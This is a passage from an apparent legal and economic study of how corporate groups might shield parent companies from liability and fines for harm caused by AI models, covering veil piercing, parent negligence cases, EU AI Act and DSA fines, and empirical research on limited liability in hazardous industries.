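A court could interpret "provider" in the same way. The AI Act's duties to test, document and correct a model make sense only for someone who can do those things, and a model company without engineers or servers resembles a tenant that could never use the building. English judgments do not bind the Court of Justice of the EU, but that court also interprets laws according to their purpose. The comparison is imperfect because the landlords' leases served only to avoid tax, whereas the model company may really sell the model, employ salespeople and serve customers.

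### The parent's own conduct

In a direct liability claim, the victim must prove that the parent itself broke a duty and caused the harm. The victim does not have to show that the parent abused the company form, and it doesn't matter how much money the subsidiary had or how well it kept its records. When a court pierces the veil, by contrast, it makes the parent pay the subsidiary's debt even if the parent's own staff did nothing careless.

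The leading American judgment, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned a federal law that assigned an obligation by role, requiring whoever had owned or operated a polluted site to pay for cleaning it up. A subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods) had run a chemical plant in Michigan that contaminated the surrounding ground. The government wanted the parent to pay as an operator.

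The US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not an operator of its subsidiary's plant just because it controls the subsidiary. It becomes one if it manages or directs the plant's operations "having to do with the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste", or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Economists later used the ruling to study whether parent companies allow more pollution when they are better protected from liability.

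The court treated some involvement as normal for an owner, including monitoring the subsidiary's results, approving its budget and setting general policies. Directors of both companies also create little risk for the parent, because courts presume they are acting for the subsidiary when they make decisions about its plant. The risk is greater if someone who works only for the parent manages the plant. CPC's environmental manager had played a conspicuous part in handling the plant's waste problems, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer look at what he had done.

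In England, *Chandler v Cape* (2012) involved the same Cape that had defeated the Texas workers. David Chandler had worked for one of its English subsidiaries, loading bricks near an open-sided building where the company made asbestos boards, and dust from it blew across the site. By the time he fell ill decades later, the subsidiary no longer existed and had left no insurance that covered him. The Court of Appeal made Cape pay because the parent itself had owed him a duty.

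The court gave four reasons that could support such a duty. The parent and subsidiary were in the same line of business in the relevant respect. The parent knew, or should have known, more than the subsidiary about health and safety in that industry. It also knew, or should have known, that the subsidiary's way of working was unsafe. And it should have foreseen that the subsidiary or its workers would rely on it to use its knowledge to protect them. Cape employed a doctor and a scientist who dealt with asbestos risks for the whole group. Lady Justice Arden stressed that the court was not piercing the corporate veil.

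The Supreme Court widened the argument for parent liability in *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019). About 1,800 Zambian villagers claimed that a copper mine had poisoned the rivers they used for drinking and farming. They sued both the local company that ran the mine and Vedanta, its parent in London. Lord Briggs held that ordinary negligence law applies to parents, with no special test. Whether a parent owes a duty depends on how far, and in what way, it took over, supervised or advised on the management of the relevant activity. Vedanta's published reports described its control over environmental standards at its mines, and the court considered them good evidence for the villagers. Lord Briggs added that a parent that publicly claims to supervise a subsidiary may owe a duty even if it then fails to do so.

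In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), more than 40,000 people from two Nigerian communities sued over oil spills from pipelines run by Shell's local subsidiary. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent, partly because it thought group-wide safety policies could not create a duty of care. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the claim continue. It also criticised the lower courts for deciding disputed facts before the parent had disclosed its internal documents. This matters to victims of AI accidents because the evidence of who decided to release a model will mostly be in the parent's files.

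Both Supreme Court rulings considered whether the claims had a real prospect of success. Neither found that the parent had been careless, so *Chandler* remains the firmer authority for holding a parent liable. All three English judgments dealt with harm from an industrial process. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the victims must first persuade a court that the developer had a duty to guard against other people's deliberate wrongdoing, which English law imposes only in limited circumstances.

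### Applying both routes to the model company

In the running example, the direct claim against the parent is much stronger than the veil-piercing claim, because the parent trains the model itself, whereas Cape supervised its subsidiary's factory. If the parent's engineers carelessly skip a test, the parent is responsible as their employer. Victims might need *Chandler* or *Vedanta* only for claims about what the parent let the model company do after release.

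| Fact about the parent | Direct parent liability | Veil piercing |
|---|---|---|
| Its engineers set the training run and choose the tests | Very strong: careless training is the parent's own act | Some evidence that the two companies run one business |
| It holds the weights and runs the servers | Strong if the weights are stolen or the parent ignores signs of misuse | Weak if a written licence sets a fair price |
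| Its managers sign off the release | Strong: they accepted the risk | Useful if the model company's directors never really decided anything |
| It writes the group's safety policy | Weak alone, stronger if it also trains staff and checks compliance | Very weak |
| Only it can withdraw the model | Strong if it had a warning and did nothing | Some evidence that the model company has no independence |
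| It takes most of the model company's income | Almost irrelevant | Strong if the payments exceed what the parent supplies in return |

Thompson's count supports the modest entries for veil piercing. Courts pierced the veil in only 43 percent of the decisions that mentioned shared directors, close to the overall rate. The figure was 57 percent for decisions that mentioned domination by the owner and 86 percent for those that found the owner's and the company's affairs intertwined. Control of the subsidiary is therefore a rather weak argument for piercing unless the parent has also failed to keep the companies' affairs separate, for example by paying its own bills from the subsidiary's account.

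The group could try to weaken the direct claim by making the engineers employees of the model company. If they also took orders from its managers and had the power to delay a release, their mistakes would mainly be the model company's. But the parent would then have given up much of its control. If the parent kept that control and changed only the employment contracts, a court following *Vedanta* would still ask who had managed the training.

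Suppose the accident causes €1 billion in harm and the model company can pay only €50 million. If the court pierces the veil, the parent owes the remaining €950 million. If the victims prove that careless training caused the accident, they can sue the parent for the full €1 billion. If the parent tested the model carefully, a negligence claim against it fails. The model company might still owe damages under strict liability, but the victims could collect only its €50 million.

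Direct liability also works better than veil piercing when the developer sells the model to a weak buyer. Veil piercing makes a company's owners liable, and the seller does not own the buyer. But the seller trained the model, and if it still runs the servers under an exclusive licence, it also manages the activity that causes the harm. Lord Briggs based the parent's duty on ordinary negligence, so his reasoning does not depend on who holds the shares.

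Neither route automatically makes the parent pay a regulator's fine. A negligence judgment compensates victims but does not make the parent the provider. The regulator would have to show that the parent's own conduct put it in the regulated role, as the government tried to do in *Bestfoods*. That is fairly easy under SB 53, which regulates whoever trained the model, and harder under the AI Act, where the provider must also place the model on the market under its own name. EU competition law does not require this proof because it treats the whole undertaking as the offender.

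### Recovering assets that the group has moved

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover property that a debtor gave away to keep it from them. Most American states have adopted the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act or its similar predecessor. A court can undo a transfer if the debtor made it with intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" any creditor. It can also do so without proof of intent if the debtor received too little in return and either kept unreasonably small assets for its business or should have expected debts it could not pay. Both grounds protect people whose claims arose after the transfer.

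People whom a model has not yet harmed cannot ask a court to stop the model company's payments to its parent, because they have no claim against the company and so are not its creditors. After an accident, victims can challenge past payments, but usually only those made in the previous four years, with some extra time for deliberate fraud that they could not have discovered earlier. A group that moves the money out of its model company and then goes five years without an accident may therefore be safe from such challenges.

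Suppose the model company paid its parent €19 million a year for a licence worth €9 million. The victims might recover the €10 million annual overpayment for the four years before the accident, or €40 million in total. Together with the €50 million still in the company, that would cover 9 percent of €1 billion in harm. The parent would bring expert witnesses to testify that access to a frontier model is worth the full €19 million a year, and their testimony would be hard to refute because there is no open market in such licences.

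A model company that had few assets from the start is a harder case. It never owned the parent's computers, brand or cash, so it never gave them away. The parent named the model company as provider, which moved a duty but left the parent's assets in place. A court therefore has no transfer of assets to reverse under fraudulent-transfer law, even if the parent clearly meant to escape the duty.

English law is more generous to people whose claims arise later. Section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986 allows a court to reverse a transfer made at too low a price if one purpose was to put assets beyond the reach of a person who "may at some time" make a claim. The debtor need not have had a particular victim in mind. But this provision also applies only if there was a transfer.

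### The reward for keeping a distance

The judgments on direct liability can discourage a parent from overseeing safety at its subsidiary. Cape employed specialists who studied the dangers of asbestos, and their knowledge helped Chandler win. Vedanta's reports about its environmental standards helped the villagers. A lawyer who wanted only to protect the parent might therefore advise it not to send safety experts to the subsidiary, carry out checks or make promises. Parents have a similar incentive under *Bestfoods*, because a parent that sets a budget and waits for the profits stays within the normal role of an owner.

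Suppose a model company does its own training, and its parent, which has stayed out of the work, is deciding whether to supervise safety. Supervision would cost €3 million and make a €1 billion accident less likely, by as much as the tests in the economic theory section did. If the parent stays out, its expected loss is €0.5 million. If it supervises, it pays €3 million, still has an expected loss of €0.1 million, and risks a court later finding its supervision careless. Staying out is at least €2.6 million cheaper for the parent, although supervision would reduce expected harm to society by €8 million.

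A parent's incentive to supervise less has limits. Greater involvement does not by itself make the parent liable, because a parent that supervises carefully has not been negligent. It may also want to supervise to protect its reputation or to make sure the model works. And a parent that trains the model already faces a direct claim for careless training, which it cannot avoid by checking less. The incentive is therefore strongest for work the parent could plausibly leave to others, such as monitoring how the model company's customers use the model, investigating complaints or auditing a developer it has recently bought.

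A duty to supervise would remove the reward for keeping away. If the parent were liable for failing to supervise, keeping away would expose it to the whole €1 billion, an expected loss of €10 million, compared with €3.1 million for careful supervision, so it would supervise. Its knowledge and involvement would then help its defence, as evidence that it had done its duty.

France has had a general law of this kind since 2017. Companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a plan to prevent their subsidiaries and regular suppliers from seriously harming people or the environment. They can owe damages for harm that a proper plan would have prevented, though the victim must prove the connection. Because the thresholds count employees, a very rich AI developer with a small staff could fall below them. SB 53 applies more directly to the parent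 in the running example, requiring it to publish and follow a safety framework. The parent must therefore make safety commitments, and victims could use the framework as evidence of them.

A duty to supervise would still require courts to decide how many tests, audits and staff are enough for a technology that changes within months. A parent could also point to reports that nobody had acted on as evidence of supervision. If the duty applied only to shareholders, it would encourage them to sell to financially weak buyers, as Hansmann and Kraakman's rule would.

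## Whose turnover counts: EU group liability and AI fines

The AI Act sets its largest fines as a percentage of turnover, but two of its articles describe that turnover differently. Article 99 covers most breaches. According to *CHAPTER XII*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the penalty rules, the maximum fine for practices the Act bans is €35 million or, "if the offender is an undertaking", 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

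The European Commission's *Article 101* covers only providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not mention undertakings, so it is unclear whether "their" turnover means the provider's own or the whole group's.

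In the running example, 3 percent of the parent's €40 billion turnover would make the cap €1.2 billion. Three percent of the model company's own €20 million is only €600,000, so the cap would be the €15 million figure, which is 80 times lower. But a higher cap adds little if only the model company has to pay, because it has €50 million in net assets.

| Reading of Article 101 | Maximum fine | Most the Commission could collect | Chance of detection that makes €3 million of tests worthwhile |
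|---|---|---|---|
| Model company's turnover; model company pays | €15 million | €15 million | 20% |
| Group's turnover; model company pays | €1.2 billion | €50 million | 6% |
| Group's turnover; parent also has to pay | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 0.25% |

The last column assumes the Commission imposes the highest fine it can. With a cap of €15 million, a group that cared only about the fine would run the tests only if its chance of being caught were at least one in five. If the parent had to pay, a chance of one in 400 would be enough.

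### How competition law treats a group

EU competition law forbids cartels and abuses of market power by undertakings. A corporate group can be a single undertaking, but an undertaking is not a legal person. The Commission therefore has to impose a fine on particular companies within it, and can make each of them liable for the full amount.

In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice held that a parent answers for its subsidiary if it uses decisive influence over it. This means that the subsidiary follows the parent's instructions in all important respects and does not decide its own conduct on the market. If the parent owns all the shares, the Court presumes that it uses this influence, and the parent must prove otherwise. The Commission doesn't need to show that the parent knew about the cartel, behaved carelessly or abused the company form, as a claimant might have to under national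 law. The parent in the running example owns the whole model company and makes every decision about the model, so it could hardly rebut the presumption.

In *Skanska* (2019), the Finnish city of Vantaa sought compensation for asphalt prices inflated by a cartel, but the owners of several cartel members had dissolved them and carried on their businesses. The Court held that the companies that had taken over the businesses were liable. A group therefore cannot escape a competition claim by closing the subsidiary responsible and moving its business to another company in the group.

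A subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's conduct. In *Sumal* (2021), a Spanish company had bought trucks from a Mercedes subsidiary whose German parent, Daimler, had taken part in a cartel. The Court allowed the buyer to claim damages from the subsidiary if the subsidiary formed one economic unit with Daimler and its business had a specific link to the cartel. The second condition protects, for example, a group's insurance business from claims over a truck cartel.

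If AI fines followed all these rules, naming the model company as provider would not protect the parent from the fines. Victims of an AI accident would gain less, because people can claim damages under *Skanska* and *Sumal* for breaches of competition law, and an AI accident is not normally such a breach.

### From cartels to personal data

The Court of Justice of the European Union has carried only part of this approach into data-protection law, which places its main duties on a "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) concerned a listed property company whose subsidiaries owned about 163,000 homes. Berlin's regulator had fined the company more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data it no longer needed. A German court asked whether the regulator first had to identify an individual at fault, and whether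 the competition-law idea of an undertaking affected the answer.

The Court of Justice held that the regulator did not have to identify an individual, and that the concept of an undertaking "has no bearing" on whether a regulator may fine a controller. The concept matters only for the amount. If the controller belongs to a group that forms one undertaking, the maximum fine depends on the whole undertaking's turnover, but the fine still falls on the controller. Deutsche Wohnen, the parent company, had to answer for the breach because the regulator treated it as a controller itself, without relying on its ownership of the subsidiaries.

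In *ILVA A/S* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the same rule to a Danish furniture chain accused of mishandling data about at least 350,000 former customers. ILVA's turnover was about €241 million, and its group's was about €881 million. Prosecutors took the group's turnover into account and asked for a fine of about €201,000. The trial court refused to count the group's turnover and imposed a fine of about €13,400. It also found that ILVA had acted negligently, not deliberately, so turnover doesn't explain the whole difference between the two figures.

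For breaches of the basic principles of data protection, the cap is 4 percent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Counting the group would raise ILVA's cap from €20 million to about €35 million, but the prosecutors had asked for less than 1 percent of the higher figure. The Court distinguished the cap from the actual fine, which depends on matters such as the gravity of the breach. It added that a regulator should also consider the offender's real economic capacity, including whether it belongs to a larger undertaking, so group turnover can raise even a fine far below the cap.

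The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed counting group turnover only if the parent was involved and the breach concerned the whole group. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the Court instead applied the competition-law concept without considering whether the parent was involved. A parent therefore cannot exclude its turnover from the calculation by leaving data protection to the subsidiary.

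A high cap also does not guarantee a high fine. In June 2026, a Berlin court cut Deutsche Wohnen's fine to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked to build a compliant system (Lauwereys, 2026, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*).

### A large fine on a small company

If the Commission followed the data-protection approach, most of a €1.2 billion fine on the model company would go unpaid. The parent would lose only its shares in the model company, unless it chose to pay the fine to keep selling in Europe.

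A fine that large could also harm victims. Suppose people injured by the model have claims of €1 billion, and the Commission's €1.2 billion fine ranks equally with them when the company fails. The victims would receive about €23 million of the €50 million instead of all of it. National insolvency law may rank fines behind other debts, which would avoid this. Making the parent pay the fine would avoid it too, because the Commission would not need the model company's money.

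### The decision against X

The European Commission has tried to go further under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which also places its duties on a "provider". *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the first to find a breach of the DSA, imposed three fines totalling €120 million over the social network X's misleading blue checkmarks, inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

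The Commission decided that the provider of X consisted of four legal persons: Elon Musk, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and X Internet Unlimited Company, the Dublin subsidiary through which X operates in Europe. The decision names all four as addressees and makes them jointly and severally liable.

Earlier, the Commission had also treated SpaceX, Neuralink, The Boring Company and the AI developer xAI as part of the provider, because Musk controlled them. The final decision is not addressed to any of them. The Commission did include xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings, but because it also owns X.

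In March 2025, during the investigation, X's owners placed X and xAI under X.AI Holdings. They later told the Commission that the Dublin subsidiary would have "exclusive decision-making authority" over X in the EU. The Commission still held the parents responsible. It relied on the *Akzo Nobel* presumption because X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned all of the Dublin company through other subsidiaries. Its evidence of Musk's control included his own posts announcing changes to the checkmarks and suggesting that he was involved in ending free access to X's data.

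X objected that the DSA says "provider", not "undertaking", and that only a company that supplies the service can fulfil the duties. The Commission replied that the DSA does not define "provider", so the word has its everyday meaning, which can include a group acting as one business. It added that a subsidiary that carries out its parent's decisions cannot ensure compliance alone, so the duties must also apply to whoever makes those decisions. That reasoning fits the model company closely, since only its parent can retrain or withdraw the model.

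X also relied on *Sumal* to argue that the Commission had to show a specific link between each company's business and the breach. The Commission answered that this condition protects subsidiaries from claims about their parents' conduct and does not apply when a regulator holds a parent responsible for its subsidiary. It cited *Skanska* in support, which is slightly awkward because that case was about successors to dissolved companies.

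Reports differ on whose turnover the Commission used. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the Commission had not based the fine on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. In its decision, however, the Commission claimed the right to count them, defining the relevant turnover as that of the whole economic unit Musk controls. It asked for that figure, but X's owners supplied only X Holdings' turnover. The Commission noted that its fines were below the DSA's cap of 6 percent of turnover even if only X Holdings was counted. This implies that X Holdings had a turnover of at least €2 billion and that counting Musk's other companies made no difference to whether the fines were lawful.

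The Commission also applied the 6 percent cap separately to each of the three breaches. If it did the same under Article 101, the model company could be fined more than €15 million in total for several breaches, even if the group's turnover were not counted.

### The court challenge

*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court registered three actions on 16 February 2026, one each from Musk and X.AI Holdings and one brought jointly by the two X companies. The official notice of X.AI Holdings' action, EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), summarises eight grounds. The company argues that competition law's treatment of groups is an exception to the rule that people answer only for their own conduct, and that the Commission cannot extend that exception to the DSA without the legislature's permission.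 It also objects that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed, since the breaches began in August 2023.

In September, the United States applied to intervene in the other two cases in support of Musk and the X companies. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) expresses "significant concerns" about the Commission's method of deciding who is the "provider" and questions whether it is consistent with the principle of the corporate veil. It also objects that the approach involved unrelated American companies. That objection fits the Commission's first position better than its final one, though in the final decision the Commission still claims the right to count those companies' turnover.

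The cases were still pending in late September, when a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was ready to defend the decision in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If the General Court rejects the Commission's treatment of groups under the DSA, the Commission will find it very difficult to defend the same treatment under the AI Act. A victory would help the Commission less, because the two laws are worded differently.

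### Reading Article 101

The argument for counting the group's turnover rests on the purpose of the fine. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Court relied on the same words in *Deutsche Wohnen* when it took account of the whole undertaking. If only the provider's turnover counted, a group could set its maximum fine by choosing which subsidiary to name as the provider. It would also be strange for the Act to count the group's turnover in fines over a banned chatbot but not in fines over a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

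The argument against using group turnover is that the legislators wrote "undertaking" in Article 99 but left it out of Article 101. The Commission would reply that they needed the word in Article 99 to distinguish businesses from other offenders, such as individuals, but not in Article 101, because nearly everyone who can train a general-purpose model is a business. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since the definition of provider also includes public authorities.

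Comparison with other EU laws favours the narrower reading. The preamble to the data-protection law states that "undertaking" has its competition-law meaning when regulators set fines, and the Court relied on that statement. The DSA defines turnover by referring to the EU's merger rules, which add up the turnover of companies under common control. The AI Act contains no such statement or reference. A court may be reluctant to multiply a maximum penalty by 80 based on the word "their", because companies should be able to tell from the law what penalty they face.

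The Court would probably count the group's turnover, because its recent judgments give much weight to whether a fine can deter. But the narrower reading is quite strong, and the legislators could have removed the doubt with one word when they amended the Act in July 2026.

Making the parent pay is harder to justify. The Commission's argument in the X case depends on the DSA not defining "provider", which the AI Act does. Its definition opens with the same list of persons and bodies as the definition of "controller" in data-protection law, and the Court has held that a controller's membership of a group affects only the amount of the fine. The Commission acknowledged in the X decision that some EU laws use "provider" for a single person or company and others for an economic unit. The AI Act appears to use it for a single person or company.

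The Commission would do better to show that the parent is itself a provider because it develops the model and places it on the market. It could then fine the parent directly and use the parent's €40 billion in turnover, even on the narrowest reading of "their".

### Selling the provider company

Even under a broad reading of Article 101, a parent could lower the cap on a fine by selling the model company to a financially weak buyer. In the X decision, the Commission used turnover from the financial year before the decision. If the parent sold the model company two years before a fine, the parent's €40 billion turnover might no longer count towards the cap. In competition law, a former parent remains liable for the period when it controlled the subsidiary, but that helps the Commission only if it can make parents pay under the AI Act.

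The parent might also keep control after the sale through an exclusive licence and an option to buy the company back. The merger rules that the DSA borrows are useful here because they do not depend entirely on shares and also count the turnover of a company that has the right to manage another's affairs. An exclusive licence alone would probably not give the seller that right, but a contract that let it choose the buyer's products, prices and release dates might. Article 101 does not refer to these rules, so the Commission would have to persuade a court to apply them by analogy.

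### Keeping a model off the market

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the procedure for Article 101 fines and took effect in August 2026, contains no rule on corporate groups, parent companies or turnover. It mentions shared ownership only as a factor the Commission must consider when checking whether an outside expert is independent of a provider.

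The regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Once its decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect. Over these periods, a parent could take most of the money out of its model company, so the limits on recovering such payments matter for fines as well as damages.

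The Commission's strongest power over a thinly capitalised provider is to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must show at first sight that somebody has broken the Act. If the group in the running example earned €2 billion a year from the model in Europe, a six-month ban would cost it €1 billion in sales, nearly as much as the highest possible fine on group turnover. The model company's €50 million would not change that loss.

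The Commission can also demand access to a model's weights and the computers that run it. The model company has neither, so it would need its parent's help. If the parent refused, the model company would be in breach, and the Commission could restrict the model as well as fine the company.

The Commission would address the order to "a provider", so the group could try to relaunch the model under another subsidiary's name. The Commission would then have to issue a second order or argue that the first still applied. The facts and the danger would be the same, so it could act quickly. It could do much less about a model whose weights the group had already published.

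## Statistical studies: what limited liability did in other hazardous industries

Economic theory predicts that companies facing large accident claims will move risky work to poorer companies, and that companies protected from such claims will take less care. Economists have tested both predictions in oil, chemicals and manufacturing, which have many more companies than AI and decades of records.

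### Whether companies move the risk elsewhere

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied workplace hazards that cause disease only after many years. The delay makes claims easier to escape, because a small company can pay out its profits and close before the first worker falls ill. A large manufacturer therefore has a reason to shut its most dangerous process and buy the same work from a small supplier.

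American liability rules changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins studied how many small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980 and linked the new rules to faster entry in risky sectors. They estimated that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations across the economy by roughly 20 percent.

That is a very large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. A new small company in a dangerous trade may have taken over work that a large one gave up, or it may be a new competitor. Higher liability can also attract solvent newcomers, for example if established producers cut back and prices rise. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, a later study of toxic releases under different state liability laws, suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

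Oil shipping offers a more direct test. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made shipowners and operators liable for much larger sums and let states impose unlimited liability. Industry observers predicted that the big oil companies would hand their cargoes to small independent carriers with old ships and little money.

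Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found the opposite. He used US Army Corps of Engineers records of crude oil shipped between American ports. About 20 large companies, with their subsidiaries and affiliates, shipped between 27 and 29 percent of this oil from 1982 to 1989, 62 percent in 1990 and 67 percent in 1996. The large companies' tanker shipments rose by 114 percent in the United States. In the United Kingdom, which did not change its liability rules in those years, the large companies' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12 percent in 1990 and fell back the next year. Independent carriers had not left the American market, and their prices did not stay high for long, so the large companies were apparently not forced to ship the oil themselves.

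Brooks explains the result with a simple model. A carrier that cannot pay for a spill takes less care, as in Shavell's model, and the oil company may have to pay whatever the carrier cannot. In his example, a spill costs 1,000, the carrier can pay about half, and careful shipping cuts the chance of a spill from 2 percent to 1 percent. The oil company gains from hiring the carrier only if its chance of having to pay the rest is below 70 percent. If the spill costs 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57 percent. An oil company with no chance of having to pay would hire the carrier in both cases.

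The speed of the change is a little suspicious. Congress passed the Act in August 1990, yet the large companies' share for that whole year had already doubled, while their share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 30 percent until 1991. They may have acted early and operated ships they did not own, but part of the jump could also come from a change in how companies filled in the shipping records. The Act also changed both the size of the damages and the chance that an oil company would be held liable for somebody else's spill, and Brooks acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of the two.

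For AI groups, the more important limitation is that he counted subsidiaries as part of the large companies. After the Act, many of those companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often under names unlike the parent's. Exxon's shipping company became Sea-River, and Texaco took its name off a fleet of 31 tankers. Exxon cited the Act as one reason for the new name but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. The shipping figures are good evidence that these companies did not pass the work to financially weak outside firms, but they do not show that the parents left their own assets exposed to liability.

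Chemical groups also keep much of their most polluting work in subsidiaries. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on 7,400 businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. The pattern is consistent with an attempt to avoid liability, but acquisitions could also produce it, since a group that buys a factory often buys the company that owns it.

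The best recent evidence on selling to weak buyers comes from oil and gas wells. When a well stops producing, its operator must seal ("plug") it so that it does not leak methane or contaminate groundwater. Plugging typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. If the operator disappears or goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the public usually pays.

*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. It excluded large mergers and transfers within a company group, and still found that about 8 percent of wells changed operator in a typical year. Wells with little remaining revenue tended to go to companies with little revenue. Among wells that no longer produced, those that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been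 plugged five years later, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026).

Wells that large companies had sold to small ones were about 9 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that large companies had kept. For wells that small companies had kept, the gap was only about 4 points. Operator size therefore does not explain the whole 9-point gap. The buyers may have been unusually weak, or the wells unusually expensive to plug.

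The oil industry explains these sales by saying that small operators specialise in running old wells cheaply. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing, though in lower volumes, which partly supports this explanation. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, an interview about the research, Armitage says that the analysis controls for a well's age, depth, output and location but does not perfectly isolate the effect of a sale. Both explanations could be true of the same sale, since a buyer that runs the well more cheaply may also plan to walk away from it.

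### Whether protected companies take less care

The 1998 *Bestfoods* judgment, which narrowed parent companies' liability for polluted sites, created something close to an experiment. Until then, federal appeals courts in some regions had made parents pay to clean up a subsidiary's site if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere had required the government or pollution victims to pierce the corporate veil. The judgment gave parents much better protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

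*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in the two groups of regions before and after the judgment, using companies' reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency on toxic chemicals for 1994 to 2003. The sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main comparison was between plants with the same parent, so a change in the parent's general fortunes could not explain the result.

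Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries' plants released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. For subsidiaries of listed companies, the increase was about 17 percent. Releases from plants without a parent company did not change, so a regional recession or a shift in local politics is an unlikely cause. The subsidiaries' releases into air and water did not change significantly, which is consistent with the fact that the cleanup law interpreted in the judgment mainly covers polluted ground.

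Akey and Appel also found that production and employment at the plants stayed roughly the same, so higher output does not explain the increase in pollution. The plants became about 15 to 17 percent less likely to change their production processes to reduce waste, for example by modifying equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not decline, so the parents seem to have saved on the most expensive precautions.

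The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that paid their bills late, as the judgment-proof model would predict, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. It was also stronger where the parent was close to financial distress. Investors apparently expected the ruling to be valuable to parents. Share prices of parents with many plants in the affected regions rose roughly 1 percent relative to those of other parents around the day of the oral arguments, but not when the court announced its decision.

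The main weakness is statistical. In almost 85 percent of the observations, a plant reported no ground pollution from a given chemical. Because zero has no logarithm, Akey and Appel added one pound to every figure before taking logarithms. On that scale, a plant that goes from zero to one pound counts the same as a plant that goes from 10,000 to 20,000 pounds. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) showed in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* that this common method produces estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign.

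This makes the figure of 5 to 9 percent less reliable than it looks. But the results on production processes and share prices do not depend on the method, and the effect also appeared when Akey and Appel measured ground pollution as a proportion of a plant's total pollution. We can therefore be fairly confident that better-protected parent companies allowed their subsidiaries to take less care, though the size of the effect is less certain.

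Texas made the opposite change by reducing companies' protection. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to obtain a bond or insurance for environmental damage that they might otherwise avoid paying for through bankruptcy. Companies had to comply when they renewed their licences, from March 2002, and could not choose their renewal month. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) could therefore compare companies that already had to comply with similar ones that did not yet have to.

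The rule substantially improved small producers' environmental outcomes and reduced their output. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some of the costliest production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have done society more harm than good. Insurers based a driller's premium on its ability to pay for damage and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the research. A careless company therefore paid higher premiums even before it had an accident.

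The improvement could have come from the worst companies leaving, the remaining ones becoming more careful, or both. The public benefits either way, but only greater care would show companies changing their behaviour because they had more to lose. The rule also did not solve the problem permanently. A bond of $5,000 or $10,000 gives an operator little reason to spend $50,000 on plugging a well. In May 2026 the cost of plugging and cleaning up Texas's orphan wells reached a record $202 million. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) attributes this to more numerous and deeper orphan wells, as well as higher costs. The record does not contradict Boomhower's result, since the bill might have been higher without the rule.

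Two other findings support the same conclusion. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that toxic releases were less frequent and less severe in states that made polluters pay even if they had not been careless, although this result depends on adjusting for the possibility that states with more accidents are more likely to pass such laws. Oil spills from American tankers and barges also fell after the 1990 Act. By Brooks's figures, they totaled 2 to 7 million gallons a year from 1980 to 1988 and less than 1.4 million a year from 1991 to 1996. Ship inspections became stricter in the same period, so the decline cannot be attributed to higher liability alone.

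### Which finding is firmer

The evidence that protected companies take less care is clearly stronger. Companies took less care when protection increased in one case, and more when it decreased in another. The two main studies also used comparisons that rule out many other explanations. But the effect of *Bestfoods* was modest compared with the prediction that a company with almost nothing to lose takes no care. Most of the subsidiaries had something to lose, and a separate federal law still regulated waste at working sites.

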